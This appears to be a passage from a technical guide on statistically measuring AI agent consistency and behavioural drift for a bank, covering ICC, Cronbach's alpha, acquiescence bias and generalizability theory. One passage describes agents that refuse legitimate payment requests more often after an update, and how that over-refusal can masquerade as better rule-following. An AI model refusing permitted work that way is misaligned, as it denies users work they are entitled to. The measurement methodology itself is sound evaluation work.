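The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that nothing changes between the weeks. To check this, the bank can randomly split the 20 runs of each item into two imaginary weeks, record the overall difference between them, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, something may have changed over time, such as a tool or the model itself. If the bank can't find and remove the cause, it should widen its noise floor to include the difference. The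 bank can later use the same two-week comparison to check how often the finished test raises false alarms.

Single items are much noisier than the overall score. An item with a pass rate of 50% can easily pass four times out of ten one week and seven the next.

### The intraclass correlation of a single agent

An intraclass correlation usually compares people, or agents, with one another. The bank has one agent but many items, so it can put the items in the place of the people, as Mustahsan and colleagues do. The score of run j on task i is then

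Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the agent's overall average, aᵢ is how much better or worse than average it does on task i, and eᵢⱼ is the chance part of that run. Call the variance of a between tasks σ_b² and the variance of e within a task σ_w². Two runs of the same task share the same aᵢ but have independent chance parts, so their covariance is σ_b². Each run has a total variance of σ_b² + σ_w². The correlation between two runs of the same task is therefore

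ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

For tasks that an agent passes or fails, σ_b² is the variance of the pass rates p across tasks, and σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p). The table shows these values for three agents, along with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks.

| Agent | σ_b² | σ_w² | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
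| Passes every task half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes every task 95% of the time | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.81 |

An agent that passes every task 95% of the time is fairly steady, but it has the same ICC as an agent that passes every task 50% of the time. All the tasks are equally hard for each agent, so the between-task variance in the ICC's numerator is zero. In real data, the steadier agent's estimated ICC would be near 0, and Mustahsan and colleagues label anything below 0.50 as poor.

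The bank could raise the ICC without improving the agent. If it has 20 tasks that the agent passes 95% of the time and adds 20 that the agent always fails, the ICC rises from 0 to 0.90. Outcome consistency also rises, because failing every time counts as consistent, but only from 0.81 to 0.91.

Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4σ_w², since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). It therefore depends only on how much the agent varies within tasks, while the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The ICC measures how well a single run separates the tasks the agent can do from those it can't. To find out whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, the bank also needs outcome consistency or σ_w².

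### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, in October 2025, with 64 runs per question. GAIA has 165 questions for general assistants, at three levels of difficulty. They used 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The table shows their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. The last two columns are calculated from their published variances.

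| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ICC | σ_w² | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 0.69 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 0.78 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 0.62 |
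| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 | 0.64 |

On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 had twice GPT-4o's ICC, but also twice its run-to-run variance and lower outcome consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues take the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent, but the ICC rose because GPT-5's pass rates varied more from question to question. GPT-5 could answer some of the questions, while GPT-4o failed almost every question on almost every run and so had little room to vary.

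They also argue that operators should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. This rule can reject a real improvement. Suppose an agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, and an update makes it pass each task 95% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, but its ICC falls from 1 to 0. A confidence interval for the gain would be a better test.

The ICC also tends to be too high when there are few runs. GPT-4o's ICC on Level 3 fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. With T runs per task, the variance of the task averages includes σ_w²/T of chance variation, which looks like a difference between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues advise using more runs, at least 32 for hard questions. The bank can also subtract σ_w²/T from the variance of the task averages before calculating the ICC, which removes most of the bias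 but not the uncertainty.

### Comparing what the agent did along the way

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, and the bank may care about the route if auditors must be able to follow it. Suppose the agent handles a payment in three runs:

- Run A: look up the customer, check the signature, approve the payment
- Run B: check the signature, look up the customer, approve the payment
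- Run C: look up the customer, approve the payment

The simplest measure is the number of distinct action sequences, which is three here. It tends to grow with the number of runs, so it can only be compared between batches with the same number of runs.

Sequence similarity uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The similarity of two runs is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer sequence, and the measure averages this over all pairs of runs. Runs A and B are two edits apart, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A measure of the action mix ignores order and compares how often each action occurs, so A and B score 1, the maximum.

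Runs A and C are one edit apart and have a similarity of 0.67. By this measure C is closer to A than B is, although C skipped the signature check. Sequence similarity treats all edits alike, so the bank should use a separate rule to check for any step that must never be skipped.

Argument consistency is the number of argument values that two calls share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two calls approve the same amount in the same currency but have different notes, they share two of four values and score 0.5.

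Yagubyan applied these measures to 1,140 runs by six models, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Argument consistency was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time, so a test that compares their exact wording would almost always fail. The similarity scores are also noisy. When Yagubyan split the runs into halves, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66.

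To compare the routes taken in two different weeks, the bank can borrow a statistic from Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, who designed it to compare an agent's runs on original and altered tasks:

average similarity within week 1 + average similarity within week 2 − 2 × average similarity between the weeks

The statistic averages zero if the agent works the same way in both weeks, no matter how much its runs vary. It rises if runs from the same week resemble one another more than they resemble runs from the other week. Plain edit distance does not always have the mathematical properties the method requires, so Raj and colleagues use a smoothed version.

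### Consistent agents are more often right, but not always

Mehta's 8,000 runs used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. The agents could search for a document, read it or give an answer. Over ten runs of each question at a temperature of 0.7, they produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with at most two distinct sequences and 41% to 65% on questions with four or more.

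Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since agents both vary more and fail more on hard questions. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models and controlled for it. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was then −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation therefore still helps predict failure for Gemini 3 Pro, but it helps little for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B and hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

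The agents were also consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, meaning that they used at most two sequences and their most common answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistently wrong answers were actually correct, but the scorer marked them wrong because they were written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

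Running an agent several times can't correct a mistake it makes every time. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by no more than two points. Accepting only unanimous answers worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. Their accuracy rose to 87% or 88%, but 38% to 46% of the questions were left unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point.

Yagubyan found that when runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60% of the time. But an early difference is a poor warning of failure. In Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer would be right little better than chance.

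### Princeton's consistency scores

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, combine several of these measures into one score. It is the average of three numbers:

- outcome consistency
- trajectory consistency, the average of a score for the action mix and a score for the order of actions
- resource consistency, which is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a resource such as cost or time divided by its mean, averaged over resources

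If costs and times typically vary by 25% of their mean, resource consistency is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. They run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allows it. They warn that this temperature setting may overestimate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for 15 agents, averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. These were the ranges in late November 2026:

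| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Action mix | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Combined consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Every agent was more consistent in its mix of actions than in their order. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of the tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80) because it kept failing the same tasks. Scores depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The newest model on the tracker dates from May 2026, so the ranges do not cover the strongest current models.

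Measured outcome consistency is too high when there are few runs per task. An agent that passes each task half the time should score 0, but in five runs it can never pass exactly half, and its expected score is 0.2. With K runs per task and a true value of C, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. Correcting for this would change Princeton's range of 0.55 to 0.87 to about 0.44 to 0.84, but it would not change the tracker's ranking by outcome consistency, because every agent had five runs per task. If the bank ran its old agent 20 times per item and its new one only five times, the new agent would look more consistent even if the two were identical.

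## Checking whether the items measure one thing

The bank's noise floor applies to an overall score, the sum of the results on 40 items. That score measures a single behaviour only if the results tend to rise and fall together. If half of the items measure caution about payments and the other half measure politeness, a change in the total could come from either.

### Cronbach's alpha and the Spearman-Brown formula

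Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of items. The variance of a total equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. If the items do not vary together, the covariances are zero, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. If all the items give identical scores, alpha is 1.

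Suppose ten items each have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.3. The item variances add up to 10. There are 45 pairs, so the variance of the total is 10 + 2 × 45 × 0.3 = 37, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/37), or 0.81. The standardised version of alpha needs only the average correlation between items, r, and gives the same answer here:

standardised α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is a case of the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

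new reliability = m × old reliability / (1 + (m − 1) × old reliability)

where m is the new length divided by the old one. Doubling the ten-item test would raise its reliability from 0.81 to 0.90, and cutting it to five items would lower it to 0.68. The same formula gave the reliability of an average over many runs earlier.

A high alpha does not prove that a test measures one thing. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) lists a single underlying trait among the assumptions of the method, so the method can't establish that there is one. Ten items in two unrelated groups of five, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and zero between the groups, still have an alpha of 0.78. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so 40 items that correlate at only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.82.

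### Who the subjects are

The variances in these formulas are calculated between subjects. When psychologists test people, each person is a subject, but researchers who test language models have to choose what counts as one, and the meaning of alpha depends on that choice.

The bank has 20 runs of each item from its two weeks of measurement, and might treat the 20 rounds as 20 subjects to compute alpha. Every run started in a fresh session, so passing item 1 in a given round has no bearing on passing item 2 in that round. The covariances between items are therefore zero apart from chance, and alpha will be near 0 whether the agent is steady or erratic. With only 20 rounds, though, chance can push alpha anywhere from about −1 to 0.4. If the agent never varies, alpha is undefined because the variance of the total score is zero.

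Alpha can be high if the model answers all the items in a single reply. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), two models judged a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Each model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this judgement was in one reply, and both rated it poorly. Over 210 sessions, GPT-4o's four ratings had an alpha of 0.876. But if a model has just rated fairness as 2, that rating is in its context when it rates justness, so the ratings can agree without any lasting disposition behind them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible rating on all four items in 99.5% of its responses, which left too little variance to calculate alpha.

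Another of their experiments suggests how strongly earlier answers can influence later ones. Claude estimated the chance that a person who had performed surgery was the doctor rather than the nurse. It answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when it made those estimates afterwards.

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 models that answered 68 survey items in one text with 14 that returned separate probabilities for each item. Thirty-three of the 47 reproduced the human pattern of correlations between items better than any of the 14. This is consistent with the idea that answers in one text influence each other, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

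### Prompts and simulated people as subjects

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave four models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with 2,500 versions of the prompt. The versions combined five instruction templates, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two orders of the answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the versions, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.

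Huang and colleagues concluded that the model had satisfactory internal consistency, but they list as a limitation that the changes in wording rule out Cronbach's alpha. Their result is about parallel forms, since it shows that trait scores change little when the prompt changes. The comparison with people also makes the model look steadier than it should, because the human figures include real differences between individuals. A fairer comparison would give one person many versions of the same questionnaire. An operator may find the exceptions more useful, the 77 settings in which the model gave very different answers. Nearly all of these combined number labels, a descending order of options, and Chinese or Arabic text.

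Other researchers create differences between subjects by giving one model many personas. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used short biographies, such as one of an army pilot who enjoys building computers, because "controlled variation was required to statistically test for reliability". In *LMLPA* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered a questionnaire under at least 220 different system prompts, and every alpha was above 0.8. A model playing a talkative character will tend to endorse all the items about talkativeness, so these alphas are evidence that answers to the items vary together across personas, not that an agent with one fixed persona will get the same score when tested again.

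*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports alpha separately from how well scores repeat. To measure repeatability, it gave simulated respondents each questionnaire twice and changed only the random draw of their answers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average, depending on the model. The paper does not call this test-retest reliability because a retest with people also captures changes in the person and the occasion.

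In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 real Americans and asked how each person would answer two questions about vaccines. Over ten runs, the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, on whether vaccines are safe, to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Alpha does not apply here because each attitude has only one item. Like alpha, though, the ICC depends on how much the subjects differ. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree that vaccines are safe, and its answers had about a quarter of the variance of the real ones. Its low ICC may therefore be partly due to the similarity of its simulated people, not only to noisy answers.

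Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent on the same question, yet it predicted that 34% of the people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

### A questionnaire with an alpha above 0.9

Contreras gave language models a questionnaire that began with 240 statements about habits, such as refusing requests or adding unrequested detail, and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis to cut the statements to 100, in five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

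The alphas of the five groups ranged from 0.930 to 0.974. They stayed high despite the fresh conversations because Contreras averaged each model's 30 answers to an item before comparing the 25 averages. Averaging removes most of the noise between runs and leaves the differences between models. The profiles were also repeatable, with scores from the first 15 runs correlating at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

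These alphas are probably somewhat too high. Contreras kept the statements that varied together across the same 25 models, and with 240 candidates, some would have done so by chance. Recalculating alpha from runs not used in the selection gave almost the same values, but those runs came from the same models, so a new set of models would be a harder test.

The larger problem is that the scores predict behaviour poorly. Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the same five qualities. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the human ratings explains part of this, since it would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.78. But after correction for noise, the correlations for four of the five qualities were still between −0.18 and 0.26. Claude Opus 4.6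 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40 before correction and 0.71 after it, although 25 models are too few to rule out a true value of zero.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings, so checking the questionnaire against the judges could have hidden the problem. The difference between the correlations was only just significant, and the comparison needs repeating. Even so, checks of whether the bank's scores predict behaviour should include human ratings.

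### Agreeing with every statement

A subject who agrees with almost any statement will answer all the items alike, which raises alpha even if the items are otherwise unrelated. Psychologists guard against this with reverse-keyed items. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but a neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such items to separate a trait from a response bias. They write each answer as

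answer = m + keying × (trait − m) + bias + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, and keying is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. If F is a subject's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.3, which is close to neutral, and its bias is 0.9. A questionnaire with only forward items would have given it a trait score of 4.2.

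Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% among about 21,000 people. They then analysed 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reversed items. Where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96. Where reversed and unreversed items were balanced, alpha fell to about zero or below.

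The ten-item example shows how alpha can become negative. Suppose the correlations of 0.3 come entirely from a habit of agreeing. With ten forward items, alpha is 0.81. If five of the items are reversed and their scores flipped, as the scoring rules require, the habit raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the reversed ones. The two kinds then correlate at −0.3, and alpha drops to −0.48.

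Contreras found a similar pattern when the 25 models took a standard Big Five questionnaire. The extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.167 with all its items and 0.932 with the forward items alone. Contreras used the forward items in later analyses, but the models' habit of agreeing with items could produce an alpha that high. The boldness and verbosity groups in Contreras's own questionnaire have the same weakness, because few of their reversed items remained after selection.

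The bias is probably smaller in the models that most operators use. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and their average bias was about twice that of the ten proprietary models. But the proprietary models' profiles still changed noticeably between forward and reversed items.

Tests of actions can have the same fault. Meyer and colleagues point out that if the risky choice is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Similarly, if the bank's test contains only payment requests that the agent should refuse, an update that makes the agent refuse everything more often will look like better rule-following. The bank should therefore include legitimate requests too. If refusals of forbidden payments rise from 80% to 90% while refusals of legitimate ones rise from 10% to 20%, the agent refuses more often overall but is no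 better at telling the two apart.

### Checking the bank's own items

The bank can't get a useful alpha from runs of its one agent, so it needs a panel of different agents. It could combine the agent's instructions and memory with a dozen different models, run every item several times on each, and average the results. This would show whether scores on the items rise and fall together when the model changes. The evidence is indirect, because the same scores may not move together when one agent drifts.

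A panel of a dozen agents gives only a rough estimate of alpha. If ten items have an alpha of 0.81, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.94. The panel is more useful for finding items that clearly don't fit. For each item, evaluators should correlate the agents' scores with their totals on the other items meant to measure the same behaviour. If the correlation is near zero or negative, they should reread the item, because its scoring may be reversed or it may depend on a different skill. Items that every agent passes can't contribute to alpha, so any kept as alarms should be left out of the total.

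The 40 items probably cover several behaviours, such as insisting on a second signature, admitting uncertainty and referring legal questions to a lawyer. The bank should report a separate score for each, partly because an overall score can stay the same while two behaviours drift in opposite directions. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own knowledge, found an alpha of 0.56 across its five tasks in eight models. The paper does not treat this as support for a combined score, because the tasks were designed to measure different things.

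A total can be useful even when alpha is low. For example, the share of 40 rules that an agent follows is meaningful even if the rules are unrelated. But it would be a mistake to call that share a measure of a single disposition, such as "compliance", and use it to predict whether the agent will follow a 41st rule.

If the bank also uses a questionnaire, it can check for contradictions without a panel by comparing the answers to each statement and its reversed partner. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, did this with 695 sets of answers from GPT-3 in nine languages. After reverse scoring, the two answers for each trait should have been almost the same, but they differed by an average of 1.58 points on a seven-point scale.

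### Using reworded items as parallel forms

Rewording the items is another check that works with a single agent. For each item, the bank writes a second version that keeps the facts, the rule and the correct action but changes the phrasing and the order of the details. The original items make up form A and the reworded ones form B. The bank runs both forms on the unchanged agent during the same weeks, so that nothing else differs between them.

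The bank should first compare the average scores on the two forms. With 400 runs of each form, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 5.4 points, as in the comparison of two weeks, so if the agent scores 78% on form A and 70% on form B, the forms are not equally hard. A bank that used form A before an update and form B after it would then see a drop of about eight points in an agent that had not changed. Next, the bank should compare the forms item by item. If the agent nearly always passes one version of an item and nearly always fails the other, its success depends on the wording, and the bank needs to find out which version is closer to what its staff write.

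Rewording a prompt can affect one measure more than another. Huang and Lee wrote two alternative versions of their formal survey prompt. After correction for multiple comparisons, agreement with people's real answers differed between the alternative and original versions in only one of 12 comparisons, but the fit to the overall distribution of answers differed in six of 12.

Changing the format is riskier than changing the words. Contreras wrote statements and scenarios for the same 12 tendencies, but the rankings of the 25 models on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The bank should therefore keep the same format in both forms and use both before and after the update, so that neither result depends on a single set of phrases.

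## Deciding how many items, wordings and runs to use

The bank could make its test more precise by writing more items, adding more wordings or repeating each item more often. Each costs money and reduces a different part of the error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, helps the bank decide which to pay for.

### Splitting the variance by source

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into one error term. Generalizability theory splits the variance of the scores by source:

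| Source | What it means | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Some agents score higher than others on average | Nothing, because this is what the test is for |
| Agent-by-item | Different agents find different items hard | More items |
| Agent-by-wording | Different agents stumble over different phrasings | More wordings |
| Occasion | Scores shift from one day or week to the next | Runs on more days |
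| Scorer | Some scorers are stricter, or strict about different things | More scorers |
| Run | The same agent gets different results on the same item | More runs in total |

A generalizability study first estimates the size of each variance component from real scores. A decision study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, without collecting new data.

Suppose 12 agents attempt ten items three times each, and a scorer rates every run from 1 to 5. An analysis of variance gives three mean squares, which measure spread between runs, between agent-item combinations and between agents. With n items and T runs per item, their expected values are

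runs: σ_run²

agent-by-item: σ_run² + T × σ_ai²

agents: σ_run² + T × σ_ai² + nT × σ_agent²

If the mean squares are 0.20, 0.38 and 1.58, the run variance is 0.20. The agent-by-item variance is (0.38 − 0.20)/3 = 0.06, and the agent variance is (1.58 − 0.38)/30 = 0.04. The decision study uses these figures to predict the generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability of the agents' average scores:

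coefficient = σ_agent² / (σ_agent² + σ_ai²/n + σ_run²/(nT))

| Design | Runs per agent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 30 runs | 30 | 0.38 |
| 10 items, 3 runs each | 30 | 0.76 |
| 30 items, 1 run each | 30 | 0.82 |
| 10 items, 30 runs each | 300 | 0.86 |

The first three designs cost the same if items are free. They have the same amount of run noise, but using thirty items averages out more of the agents' strengths and weaknesses on particular items. With only ten items, even ten times as many runs add little.

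The formula omits item difficulty because every agent attempts the same items, so a hard item lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the score itself matters, as when the bank requires an average of at least 4, the difficulty variance divided by n also counts as error. With a difficulty variance of 0.05, the coefficient for ten items with three runs falls from 0.76 to 0.69.

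The analyst also has to decide which differences count as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of students' writing. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt was about 0.93, but the reliability coefficient was only 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore also gave the simulated models a preference for long answers, which none of the reliability figures revealed.

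### What the components look like in language models

Most 2026 studies that apply this theory to language models examine ratings and recommendations rather than agents' actions. Their results show how much the largest source of error can differ between tasks.

In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% and wording for 2.7%. The share for wording depends on which wordings the analyst includes. Messing excluded one that left out the instruction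 to answer with a letter, because the output limit cut off many responses. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate the teaching in transcripts of school lessons, and measured how far the ratings were from the pupils' learning gains. The choice of model explained about 7% of the variation in the squared error, and the choice of prompt about 2%. Particular combinations, such as one model rating one aspect of one lesson (19%), explained larger shares, so switching to a better model or prompt would not have removed most of the error.

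In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that models recommended. When three models answered 250 different questions, five runs of each gave a coefficient of 0.96. When one model answered five versions of the same question about gifts, five runs gave 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The run variance was almost the same, at 0.080 and 0.082, but the five versions barely differed in the number of brands they produced. An earlier edition recommended fixed numbers of runs, which Żatuchin withdrew after finding that they rested on synthetic data. The corrected edition recommends a pilot study instead. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, although the correction weakens the case for buying many runs.

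*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that does cover agents, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. On the nine benchmarks examined most closely, the coefficient for ranking complete systems, each a model with its harness, was between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model's advantage in one harness then counts as error. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for models alone by less than 0.10. The bank always uses its agent with the same harness, so it can treat the harness as part of what it measures, but it can't assume that its results would hold for the same model in another product.

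This study is about task success, and few runs in its data were exact repeats. It therefore can't show how stable an agent's dispositions are or how precisely an evaluator could measure a change in them.

### Why a change needs a different formula

The coefficients above describe how well a test separates agents. The bank wants to know whether one agent has changed, so it needs the standard error of a difference instead.

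Suppose the agent's true pass rate on item i is pᵢ before the update and pᵢ + dᵢ after it. If the bank uses the same item both times and subtracts, pᵢ cancels, just as item difficulty did in the comparison of two weeks. What remains is the true change dᵢ and the run noise from both measurements:

variance of the mean change = σ_d²/n + 2σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_d² is the variance of the true changes across items, σ_w² is the run variance within an item, n is the number of items and T is the number of runs of each item on each version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also covers versions with different run variances and numbers of runs.

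For example, suppose that σ_d² is 0.01 and σ_w² is 0.16. The first value means that the change has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across items. With 30 items and six runs, the variance is 0.01/30 + 0.32/180 = 0.0021, and the standard error is 4.6 points. If the bank used 30 different items after the update, differences in item difficulty would no longer cancel. With a variance in difficulty of 0.06 on each occasion, the standard error would be 7.6 points.

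The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At 80%, it is 2.8 standard errors, the definition that Kaplan (2026) uses in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. An observed change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true drift were exactly that large, the observed change would fall below the threshold half the time. If the true drift were 0.84 standard errors larger, the observed change would exceed the threshold 80% of the time, which gives 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

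| Items | Runs per item on each version | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 12.9 points |
| 60 | 6 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 12 | 9.8 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | 5.1 points |

The first design would miss a true 10-point drop about four times in ten. Limits of this size are common. Kaplan's were about 3 to 11 points on one set of 30 questions.

### More items or more runs

Doubling the items helps slightly more than doubling the runs because it reduces both terms of the variance. The difference is small because run noise makes up 84% of the variance in the first design.

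Repeated runs are usually much less useful for estimating a single score than for comparing models on the same items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, since most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. When models are compared on the same items, much of that uncertainty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two training runs that began from the same model, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from run noise.

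The best balance depends on what an item costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for a single score, and the same reasoning for a change gives

best T = √((σ_w²/σ_d²) × (cost of an item / cost of a run))

With the variances above, the best number of runs per item on each version is 4 × √(cost per item / cost per run). If writing and checking an item costs as much as ten runs, that is about 13 runs.

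When items are already available, it is better to use more of them. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an agent to search the web, and spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
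| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Forecasts based on an earlier set of 96 questions came within 4% of these standard errors. When Ning and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the final answers, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error hardly changed. Miller explains that removing the noise between runs can make the items differ more from each other, which can keep the standard error from falling. For example, an agent that passes one item 60% of the time and another 40% may, at temperature zero, always pass the first and always fail the second.

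### Planning the bank's test

The bank already knows its run variance, which averaged 0.15. Published values are a poor substitute. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a run variance of only 0.040 for the model Sonnet, but most of the tasks in that test gave almost the same result every time, while the bank deliberately chose items that its agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

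A team can't know σ_d² before the update, but it can estimate a plausible value by running its items on two older versions of the model. It calculates each item's change in pass rate, takes the variance of these changes, and subtracts 2σ_w²/T, the variance that run noise alone would produce.

This pilot needs more than two runs per item. With two searches per question, Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5% of the variance of a single result to differences between questions and 16.5% to differences between searches. With five searches on the same questions, those estimates changed to 31.6% for questions and 55.0% for searches. The bank also needs a rule, set in advance, for scoring runs that never finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of task-configuration combinations finished in some runs but not others, and leaving out the unfinished runs could hide a real decline.

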